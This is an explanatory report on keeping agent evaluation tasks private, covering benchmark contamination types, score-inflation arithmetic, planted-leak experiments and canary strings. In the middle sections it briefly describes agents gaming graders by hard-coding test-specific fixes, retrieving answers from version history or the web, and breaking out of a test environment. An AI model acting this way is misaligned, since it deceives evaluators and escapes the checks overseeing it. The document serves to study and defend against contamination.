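# Keeping agent evaluation tasks private: held-out suites, canary strings and benchmark contamination

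## What an agent evaluation task contains and how it reaches a model

Agent evaluation measures what an AI system can do by giving it tasks on a computer. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools. It reads instructions, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and carries on until it stops or runs out of budget. Evaluators gather tasks into an agent task suite and report the share that the agent completes. These results are the basis for claims about measured autonomy, which is how much an agent can do unaided according to an evaluation, as opposed to what it can actually do. One common summary is the time horizon, the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%.

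Inferring an agent's ability from its score assumes that the agent worked the tasks out itself, which is sometimes false for one of two reasons. Training contamination is the presence of evaluation tasks, their solutions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Run-time solution leakage happens when an agent obtains a task's answer from the environment or the internet during the evaluation. To try to prevent both, evaluators leave some tasks unpublished, in a private split or held-out set. They also put a canary string in the files they do publish. This is a unique random string that lets developers filter those files out of training data and lets others test whether a model has seen them. Developers can also search their training data for evaluation material and remove it, which is called decontamination. Whether these measures help depends on which part of a task leaked and how.

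### The parts of a task

In an invented example, an open-source Python library reads calendar files and lists upcoming events. A user complains that a weekly meeting moves by an hour when the clocks change. A maintainer traces the fault to a calculation in universal time that should use local time, and fixes it with a nine-line change to `recurrence.py`. An evaluator later turns the complaint and the fix into a task.

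Harbor is a framework that runs agent tasks, and its *Overview* gives a typical layout of one directory with an instruction file, an environment folder, a solution folder and a tests folder. The instructions here are the user's complaint and a request to fix it. The environment is a sealed-off copy of a computer system containing the library as it was before the repair. The maintainer's nine lines are the reference solution, which builders of software tasks often call the gold patch. The grader is a script that runs the library on a Berlin meeting in March and a New York meeting in November and checks the times. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a guide to the same layout, the agent sees the instruction file, a verifier runs the test script, and the solution is optional and used for sanity checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a solution anyway,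 because a known working answer proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct result.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines a widely used set of 500 bug fixes from twelve Python repositories. For each task, the model gets the code from before the fix and the text of the bug report. The evaluator withholds the gold patch (the original fix), the new tests that came with it, and two lists of tests: those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that already passed and should still pass.

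An agent would gain very little from having seen the instructions alone, since it will receive them anyway and a complaint about a meeting doesn't contain the fix. The instructions mainly help in finding the fix elsewhere, because one distinctive sentence from the complaint can link the task to the public discussion that contains it, either in the model's memory or through a search engine.

A model trained on the library's code can go straight to `recurrence.py`, the file that handles repeating events, without searching the folders for it. If the training data included a later version of the library, it also included the fix.

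The reference solution reveals almost everything an agent needs to complete the task. The hard part is diagnosing the problem, and an agent that has seen the solution can skip the diagnosis and reproduce the answer. The longer the diagnosis would have taken a person, the more work the agent avoids.

Knowing the grader is a subtler advantage, because tests settle details that instructions leave open. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks. If the instructions ask for a script without naming a file path, but the tests require a particular one, a competent agent can fail through no fault of its own. An agent that had seen the tests would know where to put the file, so on badly specified tasks like this it could outscore an equally capable agent that hadn't.

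Running the task also creates a transcript, the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results on one task. A successful transcript amounts to a reference solution that also includes the agent's commands and failed attempts. It may well be more useful training material than the gold patch, since it already has the form that the next agent must produce.

### Routes from a suite to a model

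An answer can be public without a model having trained on it. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, set four conditions for exposure in training: the task is public, material containing its solution is public, something links the two, and the dates fit the model's training period. They code the last condition as unknown for all nine leaderboard configurations they audited, so they do not conclude that exposure took place, even for thoroughly public suites.

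The most obvious way for a task to reach a model is through a scraped repository. Evaluators publish a suite so that others can rerun it, and a crawler collecting training data then copies the whole directory, including its solutions and tests.

A task can also reach a model through the public material it was built from, even if the suite stays private. The calendar bug's report, discussion and merged repair were all public before any evaluator noticed the bug. Brand and Denain point out that public repositories are an important source of training data and that open datasets such as The Stack and SWE-Fixer already package bug reports and repairs. They think it is safe to assume that current models have trained on the codebases behind SWE-bench Verified, and even on the bug reports.

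People also publish material about tasks. Security competitions are the clearest case, because contestants and organisers post walkthroughs when a contest ends, and suites such as Cybench reuse contest problems. For software tasks, Yang and colleagues ran 40 web queries about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks in August 2026. The top ten results included a page linked to the task for 35 of the queries. The answer was directly reachable for 7 and partly reachable for 23. These results come from one search service on one day, and they measure what a search can reach, not what any model has read.

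Evaluators also publish transcripts so that readers can check how an agent reached its score. Under the testing policy in *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, posts model outputs from public testing. For its newest test, it also posts replays of individual runs, which make a worked answer public when the run is successful.

Testing a model can itself expose the task. When the model runs on a company's servers, every query goes to that company. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) warned in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that evaluation can contaminate a clean model if the company reuses the queries for training. Agent tasks expose more than exam questions do, because at each step the agent sends back the files it has opened and the output of its commands. The provider ends up with the instructions, a good part of the environment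 and the agent's own solution, but it doesn't receive the reference solution or the hidden tests unless the agent has found them. The ARC Prize Foundation calls unpublished tasks "semi-private" when they are sent to outside companies' models. It requires agreements that providers retain no data, but acknowledges that limited leakage is still possible over time.

The last route is through training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, which requires instructions, an environment and an automatic score. An evaluation task has all three, and in the Harbor format the test script writes its result to a file as a numerical reward. A developer could train on a public suite directly. They could also build thousands of tasks with similar libraries and bugs, in which case the training data need not contain any of the evaluation tasks. The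 shared format makes this easy, but it is not evidence that any particular developer has done it.

### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types according to which remedy fails against each. In their account, contamination inflates a score when a system picks up clues to the answer in a way that bypasses the ability the evaluator claims to measure. In four of the types, the system gets the information in training, and it concerns the task itself, the material behind the task, a later event that revealed the answer, or the general population of tasks. In the fifth, the system gets the information during the run.

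Direct contamination means the task reached the training data in any form. Contamination is direct if a crawler collected the calendar task's directory, even if someone had translated or reworded the task so that a text-matching filter misses it. The usual remedies are to hold the task back or to decontaminate the training data. Evaluators who cannot inspect that data have to look for traces of the task in the model's behaviour. Membership inference uses a model's outputs or probabilities to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. A memorisation screen checks a model's answers for signs of recall, so that the evaluator can flag or exclude tasks before reporting a score.

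In the derivative type, the task itself stays private, but the source it was built from is public. Even if the evaluator keeps the calendar task on an offline machine, the maintainer's repair is still on the public web, where a model may have read it. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test built from published case reports. Software is arguably a worse case, because the public source contains the exact answer. The remedies are to track where each task came from and to write tasks whose answer can't be found in any single source.

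Temporal contamination occurs when a task's answer becomes public after the task is written but before a model's training cutoff. Suppose an evaluator finds an unknown security flaw in an old release of a web server and asks agents to find it too. Nobody else knows the answer yet, so a check of her sources finds no contamination. Two months later, another team reports the same flaw, and the next model's training data includes material from after that date. An agent using that model may recall the report instead of finding the flaw itself. Only tasks whose answers were still not public at the model's training cutoff avoid this problem.

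The distributional type is harder to identify. An evaluator might write fifty new bug-fixing tasks and show them to nobody, but each could still follow a familiar pattern: a popular library, a clear complaint, a small patch in one file and some tests to pass. A model trained on thousands of such tasks may have learned habits that work within the pattern, like editing whichever file the error message names, but fail on a bug spread over several files. Angulo and colleagues give a procedure instead of a threshold. Before scoring, the evaluator chooses a set of changes that should not matter to a capable agent, such as renamed entities, altered numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, then reports scores on the original and changed tasks, with uncertainty intervals. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence of this type, though not proof.

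Acquired contamination is their term for solutions leaking at run time, which they classify by the boundary the agent crosses. The agent might stay inside the test environment and find the repair in the calendar library's version history. It might search the web and open the original discussion. Or it might break out of the environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it solution contamination when answers are reached from the environment or the internet, and notes that this can happen even on a benchmark newer than the model, which cannot have leaked into training. Acquired contamination is specific to a run. A task that is clean with the network off can be contaminated with it on, so a suite's developers cannot guarantee that other people's runs are clean.

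### Does a private test set close only the first type?

Angulo and colleagues claim that it does. Part of the claim is true by definition, because they call contamination direct if holding the suite back would have prevented the exposure, and derivative otherwise. No experiment could therefore show that privacy prevents derivative contamination. How far privacy reduces the other four types in practice is an open question, and the answer varies.

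Whether secrecy protects a suite from derivative contamination depends on what the evaluator keeps secret. A private suite of old public bug fixes protects only a copy of something anyone can read. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a suite in which agents judge whether known software vulnerabilities are exploitable, also draws on public code changes, but security experts wrote the answers by hand and no online source contains them. Secrecy seems to offer real protection here, since an agent can read up on a vulnerability but can't look up the answer. *VEX-Bench* also removes the version history, and reports no meaningful evidence that the source material exposes the answers or that models had memorised it.

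Privacy does nothing about temporal contamination, since the evaluator does not control what the rest of the world discovers.

The best outside evidence of the distributional type comes from puzzles, not agent tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that presents coloured grids to the model as bare arrays of digits. The prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor its colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each digit in its reasoning. The paper concludes that the public data is well represented in the model, and that a private test can suffer from overfitting when its tasks resemble the public ones too closely. It could not establish how much this helped the model. Knowing the colour code is far from knowing the answers, so the finding supports the claim that this type of contamination can affect a private test, but gives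 little indication of how much.

The claim is too strong for acquired contamination, because an agent cannot download a suite that nobody has posted. Angulo and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a held-out set is compromised as soon as it becomes reachable online. Even if the suite is private, an agent could still find the public source of a task, or an answer that someone forgot to delete from the environment.

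Privacy also doesn't fully prevent direct contamination once the evaluator starts testing. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces. Overall, the claim is a sound warning that calling a test set "held-out" does not rule out the other four types of contamination, but it does not mean that privacy has no effect on them.

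Angulo and colleagues' scheme is also inconsistent about answers supplied by the harness, the software that runs the evaluation. It assigns everything that arrives during the run to the acquired type, but defines that type as the model actively obtaining data, and an agent that receives the answer in its prompt has not actively obtained anything. Two outside coders who tried the scheme often disagreed about whether the acquired type applied at all. Yang and colleagues instead separate training exposure and run-time retrieval from a third channel, in which the harness places answer material in the prompt or the worked examples. They confirmed incidents of this kind in four of their nine configurations. Restricting the agent would not prevent these incidents, so someone has to remove the answer material from the harness.

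### Grader gaming, ordinary learning and overfitting

Grader gaming, which means satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task, can also raise scores in a way that resembles contamination. In the calendar example, an agent could leave the faulty calculation alone and add a rule that subtracts an hour from Berlin meetings after the March clock change and adds an hour to New York meetings after the November one. The tests would pass, but users in Sydney would still miss their meetings. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the agent's action changed what it knew about the answer or what the scorer does with an answer already fixed. Evaluators need isolation and transcript review to deal with leaked answers, and better tests to deal with gaming. Both can occur in one run, for example if the agent wrote rules for just those two cities because it had seen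 the test file in its training data.

Ordinary learning is the hardest to separate from contamination, because all of a model's skill comes from its training data. If a model fixes the calendar because it has read a lot about time zones, that knowledge should count toward its score. Angulo and colleagues treat prior access as contamination only when it lets the system reach the score through something other than the claimed capability. Whether the same exposure is contamination therefore depends on the claim. Knowing popular open-source libraries is part of the job if the evaluator claims that an agent can maintain them, but that knowledge inflates the score if the claim is about a company's private code, which the agent will not have seen before.

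One such disagreement concerns SWE-bench, where some bug reports already suggest a fix. An earlier analysis by Aleithan and colleagues treated these suggestions as leaked solutions. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often contain suggested fixes and many projects ask for them. A usable test from CAISI is whether the information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. By that standard, a model may use a fix suggested in the bug report but not the finished repair in the version history, which a maintainer working on the bug would not have had.

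A developer can overfit an agent to a test suite through repeated testing, even if no tasks leak. The developer runs the suite, adjusts the agent's prompt or tools, runs it again and keeps the version with the best score, which is partly due to luck. Suppose the developer tries twenty versions on 100 tasks, and every version has the same true 50% chance on each task. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the twenty scores vary independently, the best will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the developer reports roughly 59% for an agent whose true success rate is 50%. Keeping the tasks secret does not prevent this if the developer sees a score after every attempt, and the ARC Prize Foundation accordingly warns companies not to expect continuous optimisation cycles based on its feedback. *ClawProBench* (2026), an agent benchmark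 of workplace-style tasks, lists leaderboard overfitting separately from leaked artefacts. It reports results on held-out tasks separately and proposes labels to distinguish agents tested without prior tuning on the benchmark from those whose developers had tuned prompts on its development tasks.

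## How prior exposure changes a score

Suppose a model has seen a fraction *c* of a suite's tasks in training. It completes a fraction *q* of those tasks and a fraction *p* of the ones it hasn't seen. Its score on the whole suite is then

observed score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*

If a model has seen 30% of the tasks and completes 90% of those and 40% of the rest, it scores 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. This overstates its ability by 15 points, because it completes only 40% of the tasks it hasn't seen. The excess is *c*(*q* − *p*), where *c* is the share of tasks the model has seen, *q* is its completion rate on those tasks and *p* is its completion rate on the rest. A leak therefore inflates the score most when it covers many tasks that the model could not otherwise do. If the model could already complete 85% of the tasks, a leak can raise its score only a little.

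The evaluator has one score and three unknowns, which are the share of tasks the model has seen (*c*), its success rate on those tasks, and its success rate on the rest (*p*). A score of 55% could also come from a model that has seen none of the tasks and completes 55% of them, from one that has seen a tenth of the tasks and completes all of those and half of the others, or from one that has seen half the tasks and completes 70% of those and 40% of the rest. Even if the evaluator knows *c*, *p* remains uncertain. If *c* is 30% and exposure never hurts, *p* could be anywhere from 36% to 55%. If *c* is unknown, *p* could be zero, because a model that had memorised 55% of the suite and could do nothing else would get the same score.

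Comparing one model's scores on exposed and unexposed tasks measures the effect of exposure only if both groups are equally hard. Popular old tasks are more likely to be in the training data and may also be easier. If a model completes 90% of the exposed tasks and 40% of the others, but would have completed 60% of the exposed ones anyway, exposure added 30 points, not the full 50-point gap. To find out how the model would have scored without exposure, researchers have to add tasks to the training data themselves.

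### Test questions planted in training

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so contaminated and clean models of the same size were trained on the same total amount of text. In this experiment *c* was 1, and the researchers measured how *q* depends on the number of copies.

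With 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training text, the models did about as badly as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's, yet larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

At low doses, the scores did not reflect the full effect. The team also measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference solutions. After a single copy, almost every model already had lower cross-entropy than the team's fitted curve predicts for a clean model with unlimited computing power. That prediction extrapolates from very small models to infinity, so I would not rely much on the comparison to measure the effect of one copy. It does suggest that exposure to a test can change a model's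 probabilities well before it changes any answer from wrong to right.

The models had not learned any mathematics from the copies. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, success fell to 0.04% or less, the same level as the clean models. Models this small can solve almost no MATH problems unaided, so *p* was close to zero and they could score only by reciting.

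Models that already have some ability at the task seem to behave differently. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) further trained (fine-tuned) four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture that included 100 questions from GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, and held out another 100 for comparison. Each model was trained four times with different random seeds. Training on a question raised accuracy by 25 points on its original wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, relative to the change on the held-out questions. About three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to new wording, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%.

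The two experiments differ in model size, problem difficulty and when the leak occurred during training, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A plausible explanation is that a model needs some competence to recognise a reworded problem and apply what it learned from the original.

The gain on the original wording also varied widely around the average. It was 12.5 points for one model and 46 for another, OLMo-2-1B. In one of its runs, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the untouched questions, which means much of its gain came from avoiding the drop that fine-tuning caused on the other questions.

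Exposure can also lower a score. Opoku and Banahene leaked questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. Their training records ended with the letter of the right answer, but their scorer ignored letters and picked the option whose text had the highest probability under the model. The model learned to favour whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When they replaced the letter with the text of the right answer, the same leak raised accuracy by 49 points relative to untouched questions. So *q* can fall below *p*, and the effect of a leak depends on whether the form of the leaked material matches what the test scores, as a successful transcript does.

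### Why long solutions are harder to recite

A multiple-choice answer may take a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. A written solution takes dozens or hundreds, and a model reciting from memory can get any of them wrong. If it gets each token right with probability 0.99, it will recite 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, 400 tokens 2% of the time, and 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts.

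Real models do better than this, because each correct token gives them more of the memorised text to continue from. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the negative log-probability of the correct token at position *t* was roughly *E* + *At*^(−*α*) for most of their models. *E* is the part of the error that never goes away, *A* sets the size of the part that shrinks, and *α* is how fast it shrinks. Adding this up over a solution of *T* tokens gives the approximate chance of reciting all of it:

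*P*(*T*) ≈ exp[−*E*(*T* − 1) − (*A*/(1 − *α*))(*T*^(1−*α*) − 1)]

If *E* is clearly above zero, the chance of reciting a whole solution falls exponentially with its length, so the model has almost no chance of reciting a long one. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is below 1, the chance falls more slowly but still tends to zero. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, as happened at high contamination, the errors shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, and the chance levels off at exp[−*A*/(*α* − 1)] however long the solution is. With *A* = 0.5 and *α* = 1.5, for example, the model would recite a solution of any length at least 37% of the time.

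Sampling temperature changes these odds. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, and any one of them can cause an error in a recitation. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with 10 copies or fewer. For models with 1,000 copies, the same change cut scores by a factor of up to 40, down to the level of clean models.

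Raising the temperature to 1 reduced accuracy most on long solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, the change removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" because it separates memory from ability. That seems fair for models that can only reproduce memorized text. But the formula gives the chance of reproducing one particular text, and a stronger model that departs from that text may still be able to work out the rest of the answer.

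### Dilution and forgetting

After training on a leaked task, a model usually continues training on other text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argued in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that this further training can make a small leak harmless. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice tests into the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and held out 10,000 others. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal.

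| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies of the multiple-choice questions added 6 points to the smallest model's score and 16 to the largest's, whereas 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect. This is probably because a small shift towards one option is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, while a written solution requires the model to produce the whole chain of steps.

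The advantage shrank as the models trained on more text. With 12 copies of each question spread through training, the smallest model gained 18 points when trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but showed no measurable gain at fifteen times that amount. In another run, the team inserted all the copies early in training. After the model had trained on a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of fresh text, even questions repeated 144 times gave it no advantage.

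The text had to be fresh, though. When the team trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the effect remained. Copies spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect than copies concentrated at the beginning or the end.

Forgetting also occurred in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B. Training it on four copies of four tests raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

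Later experiments support the basic finding. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. The extra training made the MATH solutions more probable for clean models and less probable for heavily contaminated ones. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted test items up to 256 times into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and the models could forget items that appeared only early in training.

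Raw copy counts are therefore a poor guide to large models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 2% of which would be over 200,000 copies of MATH. The number needed to affect a score is probably much lower, since larger models memorise more from the same exposure, but none of these experiments was large enough to find it.

The advantage a model gains from contamination can seem to disappear and then return with further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) used four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and put five copies each of GSM8K and MBPP, a test of short Python programs, into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. The contaminated models at first scored higher than clean ones, but the gap then almost closed. After further training on separate, uncontaminated problems, it reopened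 to more than 2 points in most cases, with a maximum of 4.

The type of further training affected what the gap meant. Fine-tuning on worked solutions helped the contaminated models only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also helped them on related tests that had not leaked, so part of that gap looks like real learning.

These differences are small. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so at an accuracy near 50% the paper's own formula gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way on the gap for a single model, not counting variation between training runs. The effect is believable because the gap reopened in both model families, but its size is uncertain.

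In an apparently opposite result, Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made the leaked solutions less probable in models that had seen the test more than 10 times. Both results can be right, because Kocyigit and Yildirim used only five copies and compared contaminated models with clean ones, while Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning.

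I think models do forget leaked tasks, but this only weakly protects a public agent suite. Forgetting requires a lot of fresh training after the leak, so it doesn't help with tasks that a developer uses in the final stage of training. People also copy and discuss popular suites for years, which is close to the evenly spread repetition whose effect lasted longest. Some released models have evidently not forgotten, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models can reproduce complete test questions with their answers.

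### Partial recall in agent tasks

An agent can benefit from prior exposure without reproducing a long passage from memory. To fix the calendar bug, it has to find `recurrence.py`, realise that the calculation should use local time, and write a patch that passes the tests. Suppose an agent that has never seen the task succeeds at these steps 60%, 60% and 80% of the time. It then completes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 29% of such tasks. If it remembers only the file name, the first step is certain and its success rate rises to 48%. If it also remembers the right approach, the rate rises to 80%, although it still has to write the patch itself.

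These fragments are much easier to remember than a patch. If a model recalls each token with probability 0.99, it would recall a five-token file name 95% of the time and a 300-token patch 5% of the time. Choosing which file to open also resembles answering a multiple-choice question, where a few copies were enough to make a difference.

The environment also makes a poor memory more useful, because an agent can correct its mistakes in ways that a model reciting a maths solution can't. If the agent remembers a function name slightly wrongly, it can find the right one by searching the code, and if a half-remembered fix needs more work, it can learn that from a failing test.

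Remembering part of a task helps an agent at most as much as that part would have been hard to work out. Remembering which file to edit doesn't help if the error message already names it. Remembering a later version of the library might even send the agent to code that doesn't exist in the version it was given.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) is the closest controlled test of this idea, and the leak is one small fact. Singh generated 2,048 tasks, each a database query or short Python program with one value missing, such as a threshold. The model sees the task, an arbitrary key and four possible values. A private list matches each key to its correct value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and will be right 25% of the time.

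Singh tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and each kind of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. One adapter learned the values for half the tasks and the other learned the rest, with 64 training examples per value (two formats, each repeated 32 times). Every task so has both an exposed and an unexposed result from the same underlying model, which controls for the possibility that the exposed tasks are easier.

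| Model | Kind of task | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database query | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database query | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

All four gains were statistically significant, and the larger model gained more on only one of the two kinds of task. The gains were almost unchanged when Singh reworded the tasks, and were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he renamed the tables, columns and data fields. The largest gain came at a temperature of 1.8, far above the level at which models could no longer recite MATH solutions accurately. Choosing among four values gives a model fewer chances to make a sampling error than reciting a whole solution.

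The gains are modest because the models retained little. If a model either knows a value or guesses, these figures imply that it knew about 4% to 14% of the values it had trained on. Singh also ran the adapters at less than half strength and trained each only once. The model only picked a value, which fixed software put into a prewritten program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small leaked fact can raise a score, and that the benefit can survive renaming, but the gains of 3 and 11 points are not suitable corrections for a real benchmark.

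Partial recall would be hard to see in an agent's finished work. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a suite of coding tasks drawn from real projects, compared test files written by successful agents with the reference solutions and found that the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. The low overlap is evidence against word-for-word recitation, but it is little help in determining whether an agent remembered which functions needed testing.

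There is very little controlled evidence about agents. None of the planted-leak experiments above trained a model on complete agent tasks and then measured its improvement as an agent on those tasks. They used arithmetic, competition maths, multiple-choice questions and short programs, mostly in models far smaller than those evaluators care about. The nearest controlled comparison with agents concerns run-time leakage. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), two Qwen models gained about 17 and 21 points on software tasks when the fix was in the version history and their instructions told them to look there.

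Singh's design would extend to agents. A developer could write a few hundred new tasks, train one copy of a capable model on half of them and a second copy on the other half, and run both copies on the whole suite. Varying whether the training data contained the bug report, the gold patch or a successful transcript would show how much each helps an agent. Any value of *q* for an agent task is a guess until someone runs this experiment.

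## Canary strings

Keeping tasks out of the training data removes the need to estimate how much exposure raised a score. Canary strings are a low-effort way to try to do this, and they sometimes let outsiders detect tasks that got in anyway.

Suppose an evaluator publishes a suite that includes the calendar task. She generates a random identifier and adds a line like this invented one to every file:

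`calendar-suite canary 5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-a8e7-1c6f0b92d3e5`

The line is a comment in the test script and the reference solution, so it doesn't change what the code does. She includes a note beside it asking developers not to train on any file that contains it.

A developer who wants to comply adds the identifier to a list of strings. When preparing training text, the developer's software searches each document for these strings and discards any document that contains one, since deleting only the line would leave the task in the data. The search takes very little compute, and the developer doesn't need a copy of the tasks or any knowledge of them. But the software may treat each file in a code repository as a separate document. In that case, if the evaluator puts the string only on the suite's front page, the solutions will stay in the training data.

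An outsider can use the same string to test a finished model. The tester turns off web search so the model can't look the string up, then gives the model the readable part, perhaps with the first few digits, and asks for the rest. The digits are random, so the model can't work them out. If it completes them correctly, the string was almost certainly in its training data.

However, the test can't distinguish an honest developer from a careless or dishonest one. A model will be unable to complete the string whether its developer discarded every marked document or deleted only the marked lines and trained on everything else.

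### From planted secrets to benchmark labels

The name "canary" comes from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) examined whether a language model trained on private text such as emails might reveal a rare detail like a credit card number. They planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and then looked for them in the trained model. In one experiment, the canary was a sentence containing a random nine-digit number.

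Asking the model for the number would have been a crude test. Instead, they calculated how probable the model made the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers, sorted the results, and found the rank of the true one. Their measure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

For a billion candidates, the first term is 29.9, so the true number's exposure is 29.9 if it ranks first, about 19.9 if it ranks 1,000th, and 1 if it is halfway down the list. A model that had never seen the number would reach an exposure of *e* or more about once in 2^*e* tries, so an exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance about once in a thousand.

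The true number ranked first in this experiment, and the runner-up, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less likely. But the model would not have printed the true number if asked to complete the sentence, because it gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit and the true number began with 2. An outsider relying on the completion test would have missed a secret that the model had clearly memorised.

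A long identifier has too many possible values to rank them all, so Carlini and colleagues compare the true string with a random sample of alternatives. They estimate exposure as minus log₂ of the share of alternatives that are at least as probable under the model as the true string. If none of a million alternatives is as probable, this gives only a lower bound of about 20, so they also fit a skewed bell curve to the sampled values and extrapolate from it. An evaluator could run this test on any model whose weights are public. With a closed model that returns only text, she is mostly limited to asking for the string.

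In 2022, the researchers behind BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, used a canary string as a label so that other people could leave the tasks out of their training data. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, had trained the models themselves and knew exactly how many copies of each secret they had planted. According to the LessWrong essay *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the BIG-bench researchers intended their string to appear both in the tasks and in discussions of the benchmark.

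Other benchmarks later adopted canaries. Many extended the BIG-bench string instead of creating a new one, so a developer who filters for that string will also catch benchmarks they have never heard of. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that did early tests of models for dangerous abilities, had its own canary, and so do agent suites such as Terminal-Bench.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a suite for coding agents, makes canaries optional and describes them as a way to detect whether a later crawl has collected the tasks. It relies more on writing task prompts that nobody can find by searching, and on releasing new versions as old ones become exposed. It also acknowledges that a model may already have seen the public code change behind a task. A canary can't help with this derivative contamination because the original code change never contained the string.

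### How long the random part should be

The invented identifier above has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. Its standard format fixes six of those bits, leaving 122 random ones. Some canaries are much shorter, and one with six random hexadecimal digits has only 24 random bits.

| Random bits | Possible values | Chance that one guess is right | Chance that one of a million guesses is right |
|---|---|---|---|
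| 24 | 16.8 million | 1 in 16.8 million | about 6% |
| 122 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 1 in 5.3 × 10³⁶ | about 2 in 10³¹ |

A 24-bit canary, written as six hexadecimal digits, is plenty when an outsider asks one model one question. It is less suitable for searching large amounts of text, because any six hexadecimal digits are also a valid web colour code. It also causes trouble when a detector accepts near misses.

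*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector in unusual detail. The benchmark tests whether a model's decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients change with the person's name. Its 28-character canary combines the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six hexadecimal digits.

The detector scans the records that people submit to the benchmark's leaderboard. It begins by looking for an exact copy of the canary, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then looks for damaged copies by sliding a 28-character window along the text and calculating, at each position,

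similarity = 1 − (edit distance / 28)

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the window into the canary. The detector flags a submission if the similarity reaches 0.85 for any window, which allows up to four edits.

To estimate the false-alarm rate, Morla and colleagues ran the detector on 528 model-written strings (68,056 characters in total) from prompts that had never contained the canary. It flagged none of them, so the true rate for text of this kind is probably below about 0.6%. The highest similarity was 0.308.

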